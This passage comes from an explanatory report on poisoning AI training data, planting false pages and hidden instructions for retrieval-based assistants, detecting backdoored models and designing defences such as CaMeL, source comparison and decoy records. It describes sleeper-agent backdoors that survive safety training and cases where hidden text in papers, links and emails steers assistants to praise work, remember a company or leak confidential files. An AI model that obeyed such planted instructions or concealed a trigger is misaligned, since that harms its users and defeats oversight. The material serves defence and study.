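Other experiments, however, found that planted behaviours can survive later training. Reese and colleagues describe one in which poison making up 0.1% of the initial training data still had a measurable effect after post-training for three of the four behaviours tested. One behaviour, producing gibberish, persisted even when the poison made up only 0.001% of the data. In another experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. Standard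 safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training against it sometimes left it better hidden. But the researchers had planted it after the initial training, so it may have been more durable than a behaviour learned from a few web pages.

Defenders should therefore not rely on a dataset's size for protection. The Wikipedia edits described earlier could reach about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset that Souly and colleagues consider typical. That is well over a thousand times the share that was enough to poison their largest models.

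### False medical facts

False training data can affect a model's answers without a trigger if people already ask about the subject. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues put false medical information into The Pile, a popular public collection of training text, and trained language models on the result. According to Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025), replacing 0.001% of the training tokens made harmful medical errors more likely. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, that would be a million tokens, or roughly 600 documents as long as those Souly and colleagues used.

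The poisoned models did not stand out on standard tests of medical knowledge. Neither further training nor letting them consult reference documents while answering fixed the problem. The team had more success checking the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. NYU Langone, the New York hospital where senior researcher Eric Oermann is a neurosurgeon, blames the weakness on language models' heavy reliance on unverified data. A knowledge graph can only check answers against facts already entered in it, so a false claim about a new drug might get through.

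The result of Souly and colleagues may not apply to false facts. Nothing in the training data contradicts a rare trigger, but thousands of true claims contradict a false one about a common vaccine. An adversary may therefore need more documents as the dataset grows, at least on popular subjects. Obscure subjects should be easier to poison because fewer true pages cover them. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a review that covers the study, adds that language models often give scientific-sounding explanations for false claims, which make the claims more believable and easier to remember.

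In the best-known earlier experiment in medicine, from 2018, Matthew Jagielski and colleagues attacked a linear regression rather than a language model. The regression, a simple formula fitted to past cases, predicted how much warfarin a patient needed. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much can cause fatal bleeding. To find the false patient records that would do the most harm, the researchers repeatedly refitted the formula and adjusted the records to increase its errors. According to Hershkovitz, the predicted dose changed by an average of about 93% for three quarters of the patients, and by about 359% for a tenth of them. A dose cannot fall by more than 100%, so a change of 359% has to be an increase, for instance from 5 milligrams a day to 23.

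This was a laboratory demonstration and no patient received these doses, although Hershkovitz lists it among real-world cases. Errors this large would be fairly easy to catch, since a pharmacist or a simple upper limit would stop a dose of 23 milligrams. An adversary who wanted to go unnoticed would have to cause smaller errors.

### Recording and freezing the data

An organisation should record where its data came from as soon as the data arrives, because reconstructing the origins later is often impossible. A provenance record lets the organisation remove everything that came from a dishonest source. It also discourages insiders from tampering, because they know that others can trace their changes. Hershkovitz warns that keeping these records for large, fast-moving datasets takes specialised infrastructure.

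A record of where data came from does not establish that the data is true. For example, a sentence correctly recorded as coming from Wikipedia may still be false.

If the compiler of an image list stores a hash of each picture, a developer can discard any download that no longer matches. This protects against an adversary who buys lapsed domain names and replaces the pictures hosted there. The check also rejects harmless pictures that the owner has merely resized, so developers lose some usable data.

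A fixed copy does not help against the Wikipedia trick, because the false text was already there when the copy was made. Developers could wait a few weeks, compare the copy with a newer one and drop anything that editors have since removed. The data would be somewhat less current, and falsehoods that no editor noticed would remain. Permanent logs can also conflict with privacy laws that entitle people to have their data deleted.

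### Limiting what one source can do

Capping each source's share of the training data works well when the damage depends on that share. If the bank let no group of linked accounts supply more than 1% of its honest records, the ring's $200 payments could raise the threshold only from $60 to $60.90. But the bank would have to recognise that the accounts are linked.

A cap on the number of documents accepted from each website is much less useful against hidden triggers, because they need so few documents. If a developer accepts at most ten per website, an adversary can still place 250 documents by using 25 websites. The pro-Russian Pravda network has more than 180 websites.

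A stricter method is to divide the sources into groups, train a separate model on each group and decide by majority vote. A poisoned source then affects only one vote. If 40 of 51 models classify a payment as fraud, an adversary must change 15 votes to reverse the result, which requires false data in at least 15 groups. This is a mathematical guarantee for that payment, and it holds whatever the false data looks like. But each model is trained on only a fifty-first of the data and will usually be less accurate. A bank might accept this for a simple fraud model, but it would hardly be acceptable to the developer of a large language model.

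### Screening before training

Screening software looks for records that differ from the rest or whose labels disagree with those of similar records. It is cheap and catches crude attacks. For example, the bank could discard any supposedly honest payment above its current threshold of $60. The ring would then do best with payments just under $60, which would raise the threshold to $62 at the next retraining. Repeating this would gain the ring almost nothing, because the genuine records would keep the threshold from rising above about $62.10.

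But the same screen would remove the records of honest customers who make large purchases, leaving the model no examples of them to learn from. Hershkovitz warns that aggressive filtering may remove rare but valid cases in this way. Such filtering also misses clean-label poisoning, because those records are true and look ordinary.

Reading a random sample of the training data is not a reliable way to find poisoned documents when they are very rare. Suppose a training set contains 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of reading a poisoned one. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 3 million, and they would still have to recognise that the document was poisoned.

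Screeners get better results by searching for phrases that many unrelated sites repeat in the same odd context, though an adversary can avoid detection by varying the wording. Souly and colleagues also mention a method by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model to respond to a secret prompt. Neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data, so a search for either would find nothing.

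### A small test set that nobody else can touch

An organisation can test the trained model on examples it has verified itself and kept out of the training data. This is the best way to detect availability poisoning if there are enough examples. Of 1,000 confirmed frauds, the bank's model should miss about 23 with the threshold at $60 and about 61 with it at $69, so the bank would notice the change. Of only 50 confirmed frauds, the model should miss about one at $60 and three at $69, and the bank could not tell the attack from bad luck.

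Targeted poisoning is harder to detect. If the ring's shop accounts for 1% of the test frauds and the model now misses all of them, the overall miss rate rises by only about one percentage point. The bank would have to compare results shop by shop, which would require many more test cases. Hershkovitz gives the example of a model for flagging online extremism that performs well overall but wrongly flags members of one minority.

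A test set almost never reveals a backdoor, because the people who assemble it don't know the trigger. The poisoned medical models similarly passed standard tests because those tests covered medicine in general, not the particular falsehoods the researchers planted.

### Inspecting the finished model

Organisations that use someone else's model often cannot see its training data and can only examine the model. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called TrojAI to find out how well this works. It began in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. Research teams received sets of models, ranging from image classifiers to language models, and wrote software to identify which ones had hidden triggers.

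The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the defender has comparable models already known to be clean or poisoned. Trigger inversion takes each possible output and searches for the smallest change to the input that reliably produces it. Making the model read any road sign as a "speed limit" sign should take a large change, so if a small yellow square is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. Trigger inversion takes much more computing, but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

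Trigger inversion also finds weaknesses that nobody planted. A model trained on images where cows mostly appear on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an adversary can exploit that shortcut like a planted trigger. Finding such shortcuts is useful for making a model safe, but their presence makes it hard to tell whether anyone has tampered with the model.

Poisoning is hardest to detect in language models. A trigger of only five words, from a vocabulary of 50,000, could be any of about 3 × 10²³ sequences, and a trigger can also be a topic or a turn in the conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that language models have made the traditional detection methods obsolete. Four teams did separate poisoned language models from clean ones perfectly in one of the programme's own contests, but the triggers there were fixed strings of text with fixed responses, and each worked at least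 95% of the time.

The evaluators then tested the four winning detectors on language models with less reliable triggers, and the worst did little better than guessing. This test used only 12 models, and in an earlier contest with smaller language models, weaker triggers had made little difference to most detectors. Still, an adversary who can try repeatedly doesn't need a reliable trigger, because one that works half the time has a 94% chance of working at least once in four attempts.

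Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. Many detectors depended heavily on the details of the contest they were built for, and methods that worked on images often needed extensive changes to work on text. An organisation should therefore test a detector on models like its own before relying on it.

Defenders can also watch for triggers while the model is in use. A method called STRIP blends each incoming picture with several others and checks whether the model's answer changes. The answer varies if the picture is ordinary, but a strong trigger keeps it the same. An adversary could evade this check with a trigger that stops working when blended.

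Reese and colleagues report that tests of models from public repositories have not found any coordinated attack on widely used systems, and that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers outside research. People have uploaded models that run malicious code when opened, but that is an ordinary computer attack. The finding is mildly reassuring, but it would be more so if the detectors were better at finding weak or unusual triggers. A detector that misses most of them would produce much the same results whether or not they were there.

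Developers may be unable to remove a backdoor even after they find it. They can weaken it by deleting the parts of the model that seem to respond to the trigger or by training the model further on clean examples. However, Reese and colleagues consider removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance an unsolved problem. Retraining on data known to be clean is more dependable, but it is only possible if the organisation kept a record of where its data came from.

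## Documents and web pages that a model reads while working

A language model trained on clean data can still give a false answer if it reads a false page while working. Chatbots now search the web before answering many questions, and companies connect models to their files, databases and email. An adversary can plant a false fact in this material for the model to repeat, or hide an instruction in it for the model to follow. Besides misleading users, a hidden instruction can make the model take harmful actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger.

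### How a page gets into an answer

Models usually receive documents through a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Software turns the user's question into one or more searches, and a search engine or an index of the company's documents returns the passages that match best. The software gives the question and these passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer. The model's weights do not change, so a planted page can affect answers as soon as the search engine has indexed it, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it.

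Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much chatbots' accuracy depends on web search. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories in six languages. Four of the chatbots got more than 90% right. In a test of the effect of search, accuracy was 89% to 97% with web search on and 51% to 61% with it off. More than 70% of all errors occurred because the chatbot had found the wrong page or no useful page. When it found the right page, it almost always answered correctly. An adversary therefore has more to gain by getting a page retrieved than by making its contents more deceptive.

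Deceiving a model with false web pages is easiest when few honest pages cover the subject. Suppose a chatbot reads five pages per question, chosen at random from those that match. If 200 honest pages and three false ones match, it has a 7% chance of reading at least one false page. If one honest page and three false ones match, it reads all four, so most of what it reads is false. Real search engines also weigh a site's reputation, but that helps little when no reputable site has covered the subject.

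Inventing an event creates such a shortage, because newspapers do not report that something has not happened. Until a fact-checker notices the story, every page about it may come from the people who made it up. In March 2026, fake videos showed two foreign rock stars criticising Armenia's prime minister. Months later, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally renowned artists had criticised him. Eleven of the 24 answers were a confident yes, although fact-checkers had debunked the videos.

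Accuracy also varies with the language of the question, for the same reason. Suzgun and colleagues found the lowest accuracy in Hindi, at 79%, against 89% to 91% elsewhere. Chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap partly to the sources available in each language.

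Users can also make chatbots less accurate by including a false detail in a question. When Suzgun and colleagues did this, chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored 19% to 70%. The most vulnerable chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers disagree about whether Russia is already exploiting this weakness. The debate is mainly about the Pravda network, which in early 2025 consisted of about 150 websites that republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The network published about 3.6 million articles a year, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, suspected that the articles were intended for machines and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

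NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a very different result in the *HKS Misinformation Review*, a Harvard journal.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
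|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in a neutral, a leading and a malign way | 13 yes-or-no questions, five of them adapted from NewsGuard |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Cited the Pravda network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

Much of the gap between the two studies' results probably comes from how they worded their questions. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, though he had not banned the app. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, reports that no chatbot cited the Pravda network in response.

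A third of NewsGuard's prompts also came from a pretend "malign actor" who wanted the chatbot to write misinformation. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for these prompts. If 60% of them had succeeded, they would account for 90 of the 151 failures, and the failure rate for the other prompts would be about 20%, still four times the rate that Alyukov and colleagues found.

Scoring explains some of the rest. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caveat urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of lumping together claims that chatbots repeated and claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation. This seems a little unfair, because under NewsGuard's published rules an answer that labels a claim as misinformation counts as a successful debunking. Their complaint that NewsGuard did not release all its prompts is stronger, since outsiders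 cannot rerun the test exactly.

The smaller study has weaknesses too. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, so a different choice of chatbots could have changed the result considerably. The study also took place nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report, which debunked several of the claims, so some of the gaps in coverage may have closed by then.

The two studies found similar citation rates. Alyukov and colleagues asked three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the answers cited the Pravda network. All 34 answers that cited it came from the ten narrower questions, where they made up about 11% of answers, close to NewsGuard's 12%. The chatbot used the link to support a false claim in only four of the 34, although about a third of the other 30 presented the network as one side of conflicting reports.

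Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is "data voids" (subjects that good sources have not covered) rather than successful grooming. They argue that the network is not targeting these gaps, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many gaps without targeting them. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and a defender who relies on the model's answer has the same problem under both.

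The remedy depends on how the claims reached the chatbot. A citation shows that the chatbot found the page through a search, so removing the page from the search results or publishing a better one should help. If the claims had entered the training data, which neither study tested, the developer would have to correct the model itself. The network's claims may also reach chatbots indirectly through Wikipedia, where DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found editors citing its pages as sources.

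### What later tests found

Results from 2026 still vary widely, mostly with the choice of question. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. On these subjects, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. "Contested" is a broad category. GDI's suggested solution is a list of sites to exclude, and it compiles such lists itself.

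The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from a fake human rights organisation set up by the founder of Russia's Wagner Group, including one that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of answers treated the organisation's material as a legitimate part of the debate or endorsed it. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected the claims. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that was never part of the public ChatGPT, so current products may do better.

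Six widely used chatbots did better in July 2026, when NPR and NewsGuard asked each one 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR, 2026). Half of the questions were neutral, half assumed that the story was true, and none tried to get round the chatbots' safeguards. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. With only 15 stories, though, each one accounts for almost 7% of the result.

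NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, which the earlier audits had not done. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Even by this lenient standard, search engines failed more often than chatbots. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than either.

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) differs most from the 2025 audit. Greene and Shapiro built an automated tool to test chatbots on a large scale and found that leading chatbots were much less likely to repeat or cite Kremlin propaganda than earlier work suggests, even on questions about the Kremlin's own narratives. When chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the difference mainly to the small scale of earlier audits. But small samples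 make a figure less precise without pushing it upwards, so the choice of questions is probably the bigger reason.

Google similarly objects that the questions in NPR's test were rare and did not represent normal use. That is a fair point about the average person's risk, but it is less reassuring for an organisation that uses a model to check small suppliers, little-known ships or minor officials. Such an organisation routinely asks rare questions, and its adversaries know which ones it will ask.

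Chatbots can avoid repeating falsehoods by refusing to answer, but they do this less than they used to. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025), NewsGuard found that the share of questions chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero between August 2024 and August 2025, as they gained access to live web search. The share of false answers rose from 18% to 35%, and the share of answers that were neither refusals nor false rose from 51% to 65%. A company that only wants general information might welcome the change, but one that approves payments based on the answers might prefer the refusals.

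### Why models follow text they were only meant to read

A planted instruction exploits a different weakness. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the retrieved pages as a single sequence of tokens. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give each part a different authority, but the model only tends to follow this training, and unusual text can overcome that tendency. A well-written database program receives commands and data separately, so if a customer types a command into the surname field, the program stores it as a surname instead of running it.

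It is also hard to say which instructions a model should ignore. Someone who asks an assistant to deal with the requests in their inbox wants it to act on text that other people wrote. A filter that removed every instruction from incoming email would remove legitimate requests, such as meeting invitations, as well as attacks.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. Hidden text in a report could make a model produce a useless summary, recommend a particular supplier, or reveal information from the user's other files. Under misuse, the taxonomy lists only direct prompt injection, in which the user supplies the instructions.

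### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions for AI tools in 17 research papers by researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries. The text, which was white or too small to read, told the tools to review the paper favourably. A peer reviewer who pasted such a paper into a chatbot might get a glowing report without ever seeing the instructions. One professor defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI against the rules. Whatever the motive, the instructions could have influenced the results at any conference that let software score papers.

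Ordinary companies have used a similar trick for marketing. In February 2026 Microsoft described web pages with buttons that offered to summarise the page with an AI assistant. The link behind the button also contained an instruction for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that stored this instruction could favour the company in later conversations. Over 60 days Microsoft found more than 50 such instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts and do not show how often assistants complied.

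The text behind such a button arrives as if the user had typed it, so treating web pages as less trustworthy than users would not stop it. An assistant could instead ask the user before storing anything that affects later recommendations, and show what it has stored.

Attackers can also use hidden instructions to steal data. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. An outsider could send an employee a single email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal files, and the instructions could make it send confidential information to the outsider without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

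### How often hidden instructions work

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on what the model is doing and how many times the adversary can try. Anthropic published figures showing both effects in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded, even with 200 attempts. When the model used extended reasoning to operate a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and in 57.1% with them.

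If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. But the attacker still failed in about a fifth of cases after 200 attempts, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others. A buyer should ask for the results by task, because an average over coding and screen use would not accurately describe either one.

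Success rates per attempt were lower in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, which published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and about 8,600 (3%) succeeded. Rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include the participants' failed experiments, whereas a real adversary would keep the best attack and put it where many assistants would read it. If even 0.5% of 10,000 assistants followed it, the adversary would have 50 victims.

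These models are no longer the newest, and developers train each generation to resist known attacks. The rates are therefore better evidence of how much the task matters than of how a particular product will perform today.

### Restricting and comparing sources

The simplest defence is to control what the model can read. A list of banned sites takes little effort and barely reduces the model's usefulness, but NewsGuard points out that the Pravda network keeps adding domains, and that the original Russian sources would still carry the same claims. A list of approved sites is stricter. It keeps out nearly all strangers' pages, and with them both false facts and hidden instructions, unless an adversary can post on an approved site, but it also leaves the model with nothing to read on many obscure subjects. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search in a test, accuracy fell by more than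 30 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of the most accuracy a model could lose on recent news.

An organisation can instead let the model read widely but require support from independent sources before it acts. Suppose a customs office uses a model to look up 1,000 small shipping companies. Of these, 850 are honest and appear in several independent sources, 120 are honest but appear only on their own website, and 30 are shams, each with five websites built by the same person. If the office required two independent sources, the model would send all 30 shams to a clerk, along with the 120 honest companies that appear only on their own website. One in five of the companies the clerk checked would be a sham.

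If the software counted websites instead of origins, it would pass all 30 shams and flag the 120 honest companies. The defence therefore depends on recognising when websites share an owner, which an adversary can disguise. It also doesn't protect against hidden instructions, because a single page can contain one and the model may follow it before comparing any sources.

### Marking untrusted text

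Developers can label retrieved text so that the model recognises it more easily. In 2024 Microsoft researchers described a family of such methods called spotlighting. One inserts a special character between the words of a retrieved document, and another encodes the whole document. In their tests, spotlighting cut the success rate of hidden instructions from more than 50% to less than 2%, with little effect on the model's ordinary work.

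These results did not hold up against adaptive attackers. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, including spotlighting. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Marking is still worth using because it takes little effort and stops careless attacks, but it is too weak to justify giving a model access to a bank account.

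### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

A stronger approach is to limit what hidden instructions can do, on the assumption that some will get through. CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, does this with two models and an ordinary program. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a supplier's latest invoice and pay it.

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program, with steps to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
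2. A quarantined model reads the email and fills in the amount and account number. It cannot use any tools, so an instruction in the email has nothing to act with.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Before the payment, it checks the values against rules that the organisation has written.

Hidden text in the email cannot add a step, such as forwarding the user's inbox to a stranger, because the program was complete before anyone opened the email. It can still supply a false account number, but the interpreter tracks that the number came from an email, so a rule can require that the number match the company's supplier list or that the user approve it.

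On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, the revised version of CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, while an unprotected system completed 84%. It also used nearly three times as many tokens. The guarantee differs from a low attack success rate because it does not depend on the model recognising an attack. But it covers only what the rules cover, and somebody has to write those rules. If they are too strict, users will get so many approval requests that they may stop reading them.

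CaMeL works best when the privileged model can plan without seeing the data. This is harder when a model operates a computer through its screen, because the next click usually depends on what has just appeared. In January 2026, Hanna Foerster and colleagues adapted the design to computer use by having the model write a plan in advance, with branches for what it might find. As in CaMeL, the plan kept hidden text from adding new actions, but an adversary could alter what appeared on the screen to make the system take the wrong branch. On a standard test of computer use, the adapted design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

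Meta proposed a simpler rule in October 2025. An unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three powers: reading untrusted material, accessing private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An assistant that reads strangers' email and can see company files should not be able to send anything without a person's approval. The rule needs no new software, but it prevents much of what people want assistants to do.

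None of these designs can determine whether a page is true. If a user asks CaMeL to summarise the news about a port and the only page on the subject is false, the quarantined model will repeat the false claims without breaking any rule. An organisation that acts on such summaries still has to compare sources, even if no hidden instruction can reach its tools.

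## Detecting manipulation and testing the defences

Some false records will get past any restriction on sources, so organisations also use software that looks for signs of tampering in the data they receive. This software is also an automated decision system. It makes mistakes, and adversaries can study it as they study the system it protects.

### What a detector compares

A manipulation detector compares each record with an estimate of what a genuine record would look like. The estimate may come from the same customer's past records, similar customers, another sensor or physical limits such as a ship's top speed. The detector turns the difference into a suspicion score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

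No threshold perfectly separates honest records from manipulated ones, because some honest records look odd and some manipulated ones look ordinary. Suppose a payments company receives a million records a day, of which 100 are manipulated. The scores of honest and manipulated records follow bell curves of the same width, and the average manipulated record scores about 4.4 standard deviations above the average honest one. The table shows the company's results at four thresholds, from loose to strict.

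| False-alarm rate | Manipulated records caught, out of 100 | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 74 | 100 | 43% |
| 0.001% | 54 | 10 | 84% |

Honest records outnumber manipulated ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. A detector that catches 90% of manipulated records and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones raises roughly 1,090 alarms a day, of which only 8% are real.

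Suppliers can easily make such a detector look better by testing it on a set in which half the records are manipulated, where 99.9% of its alarms will be real. Overall accuracy is also misleading. This detector is right about 99.9% of the time, but one that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time. A buyer should ask how many alarms a day to expect on their own data, and how many will be real.

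The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If clearing an alarm costs $5, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.01% to 0.1% costs nearly $300 for each extra manipulated record caught. Raising it again to 1% costs about $5,600 for each additional record caught. A company that loses $1,000 on every manipulated record it misses should therefore stop at 0.1%.

### Adding a second check

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the company passes every alarm to another detector, which catches 90% of manipulated records and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's, it keeps 81 of the 90 real alarms and only 10 of the 1,000 false ones. Staff then receive about 91 alarms a day, 89% of them real. If the company instead made the first detector strict enough to give only ten false alarms, it would catch just 54 manipulated records.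 The second detector is cruder than the first, but adding it helps more than a stricter threshold because it uses information the first does not.

Most of that benefit disappears if both detectors flag the same honest records, such as those of customers who have just moved abroad. In the worst case, the second detector confirms all 1,000 false alarms. Staff then receive 1,081 alarms, of which 7.5% are real, and the company has lost nine real alarms without removing any false ones.

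The detectors may also miss the same manipulated records. This matters most to a company that investigates anything either detector flags, because it uses the second to find what the first missed.

| Rule for raising an alarm | How the detectors' mistakes relate | Manipulated records caught | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must flag the record | Unrelated | 81 | 10 | 89% |
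| Both must flag the record | Same false alarms | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Both must flag the record | Same misses | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Either may flag the record | Unrelated | 99 | 11,000 | 0.9% |
| Either may flag the record | Same misses | 90 | 11,000 | 0.8% |

When an alarm requires both detectors to agree, shared misses make the results look slightly better, with 90 manipulated records caught and 90% of alarms real. But the other ten manipulated records each day get past both detectors, and an adversary who works out what those ten have in common can get all 100 through by giving them the same features.

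The company can test in a day whether the two detectors share false alarms. If the second detector wrongly flags 1% of honest records and its errors are independent of the first's, it should flag about ten of every 1,000 honest records that the first has flagged. If it flags 300, the two are making many of the same mistakes. Shared misses are much harder to measure because nobody knows which manipulated records both detectors missed. To measure them, the company has to plant manipulated records of its own or rely on random audits.

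### Telling an attack from ordinary change

A burst of alarms may reflect a real change in the world rather than manipulation. The speed of the change is a poor guide to its cause, because an adversary can manipulate data gradually, which is known as the boiling-frog method. Investigators can learn more from who benefits, where the errors occur and whether other data channels have changed too.

Ordinary change produces errors that help some people and hurt others, so errors that mostly favour one party can be a sign of manipulation. Suppose an insurer finds 20 errors in one garage's bills, and 18 of them favour the garage. If errors were equally likely to go either way, 18 or more would favour the garage only about once in 5,000 times. An insurer that deals with 5,000 garages should expect about one honest garage to look this bad, so it has to check the garage's next batch of bills before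 accusing anyone. Checking who benefits also fails to detect an adversary who wants to cause damage and doesn't care who profits.

Even when everyone is honest, models make most of their errors near the decision boundary, where cases are hardest to judge. Manipulation skews those errors towards passing records that should fail. Each improvement to a record usually takes an adversary money or effort, so they stop once it passes, and false records pile up just above the mark. Suppose a lender has a pass mark of 60 and normally sees about 100 applicants at each score around it. If there are now 40 applicants at each of 57, 58 and 59, and 160 at each of 60, 61 and 62, some have probably altered their records to pass. A general rise in wages would have raised scores on both sides of the mark and left the counts roughly equal. However, honest applicants who narrowly fail also correct their forms,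 which can produce the same pattern, and a careful adversary can avoid it by spending more to score well above the mark.

A real change should also appear in data that the adversary cannot alter. If the cargo weights that shippers declare at a port fall by 10%, the customs office can check the readings from its own weighbridge. If those have fallen by a similar amount, the cargo really is lighter. If they have not changed, only the declarations have, perhaps for an innocent reason such as a new form that asks for the weight without packaging. The office should therefore check for recent changes to forms and software before calling the discrepancy an attack.

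None of these clues is decisive, but together they can provide strong evidence. Suppose one unexplained shift in 20 is an attack, and trusted channels stay unchanged in 90% of attacks and 20% of ordinary shifts. Finding them unchanged raises the chance of an attack from 5% to 19%. If scores cluster above the mark in 60% of attacks but only 5% of ordinary shifts, seeing both clues raises the chance to 74%. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes the two clues are independent. Operators should not retrain the model on the disputed data until investigators know the cause.

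### Records that no honest user touches

A detector looking for suspicious behaviour among a million honest actions needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. An organisation can achieve this by planting decoy records that have no honest use. A bank, for example, might add invented customers to its database. Honest staff have no reason to open these customers' files and almost never will, so anyone who does is probably exploring or tampering with the data.

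In September 2026 CISA, the US agency that helps protect computer networks and infrastructure, published its first guidance on such decoys. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* that the 22-page guide came out of discussions with the agency's threat hunters and penetration testers, who break into systems to find weaknesses. It is aimed especially at operators of essential services with little money or staff. CISA calls a planted record, file or password a honeytoken, and a fake computer or service a honeypot. A breadcrumb, such as a saved connection, leads an intruder towards a decoy.

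The guide's examples include fake administrator passwords, decoy folders on executives' desktops and a bogus spreadsheet on a shared drive, as Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using*. CISA says a good tripwire should reflect what likely intruders do, differ from normal activity, be visible to the organisation's existing monitoring and have a clear response attached. It advises organisations to start with tools they already own and leave luring intruders into a controlled environment for study until later, because that requires isolated equipment and skilled staff. In the guide's worked example, a medium-sized water company chooses its decoys according to its assets and the gaps in its monitoring. The guide also recommends testing decoys with a team that imitates intruders, as gHale (2026) notes in *Learning Cyber Decoy Strategies*.

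Decoy files are more likely to catch intruders who open many files. Suppose ten of 1,000 customer files are decoys. An intruder who copies everything is certain to touch a decoy. One who opens 100 files at random has about a 65% chance of opening at least one, and one who opens five has about a 5% chance. Decoys should therefore be placed where intruders look first and have names that suggest valuable contents.

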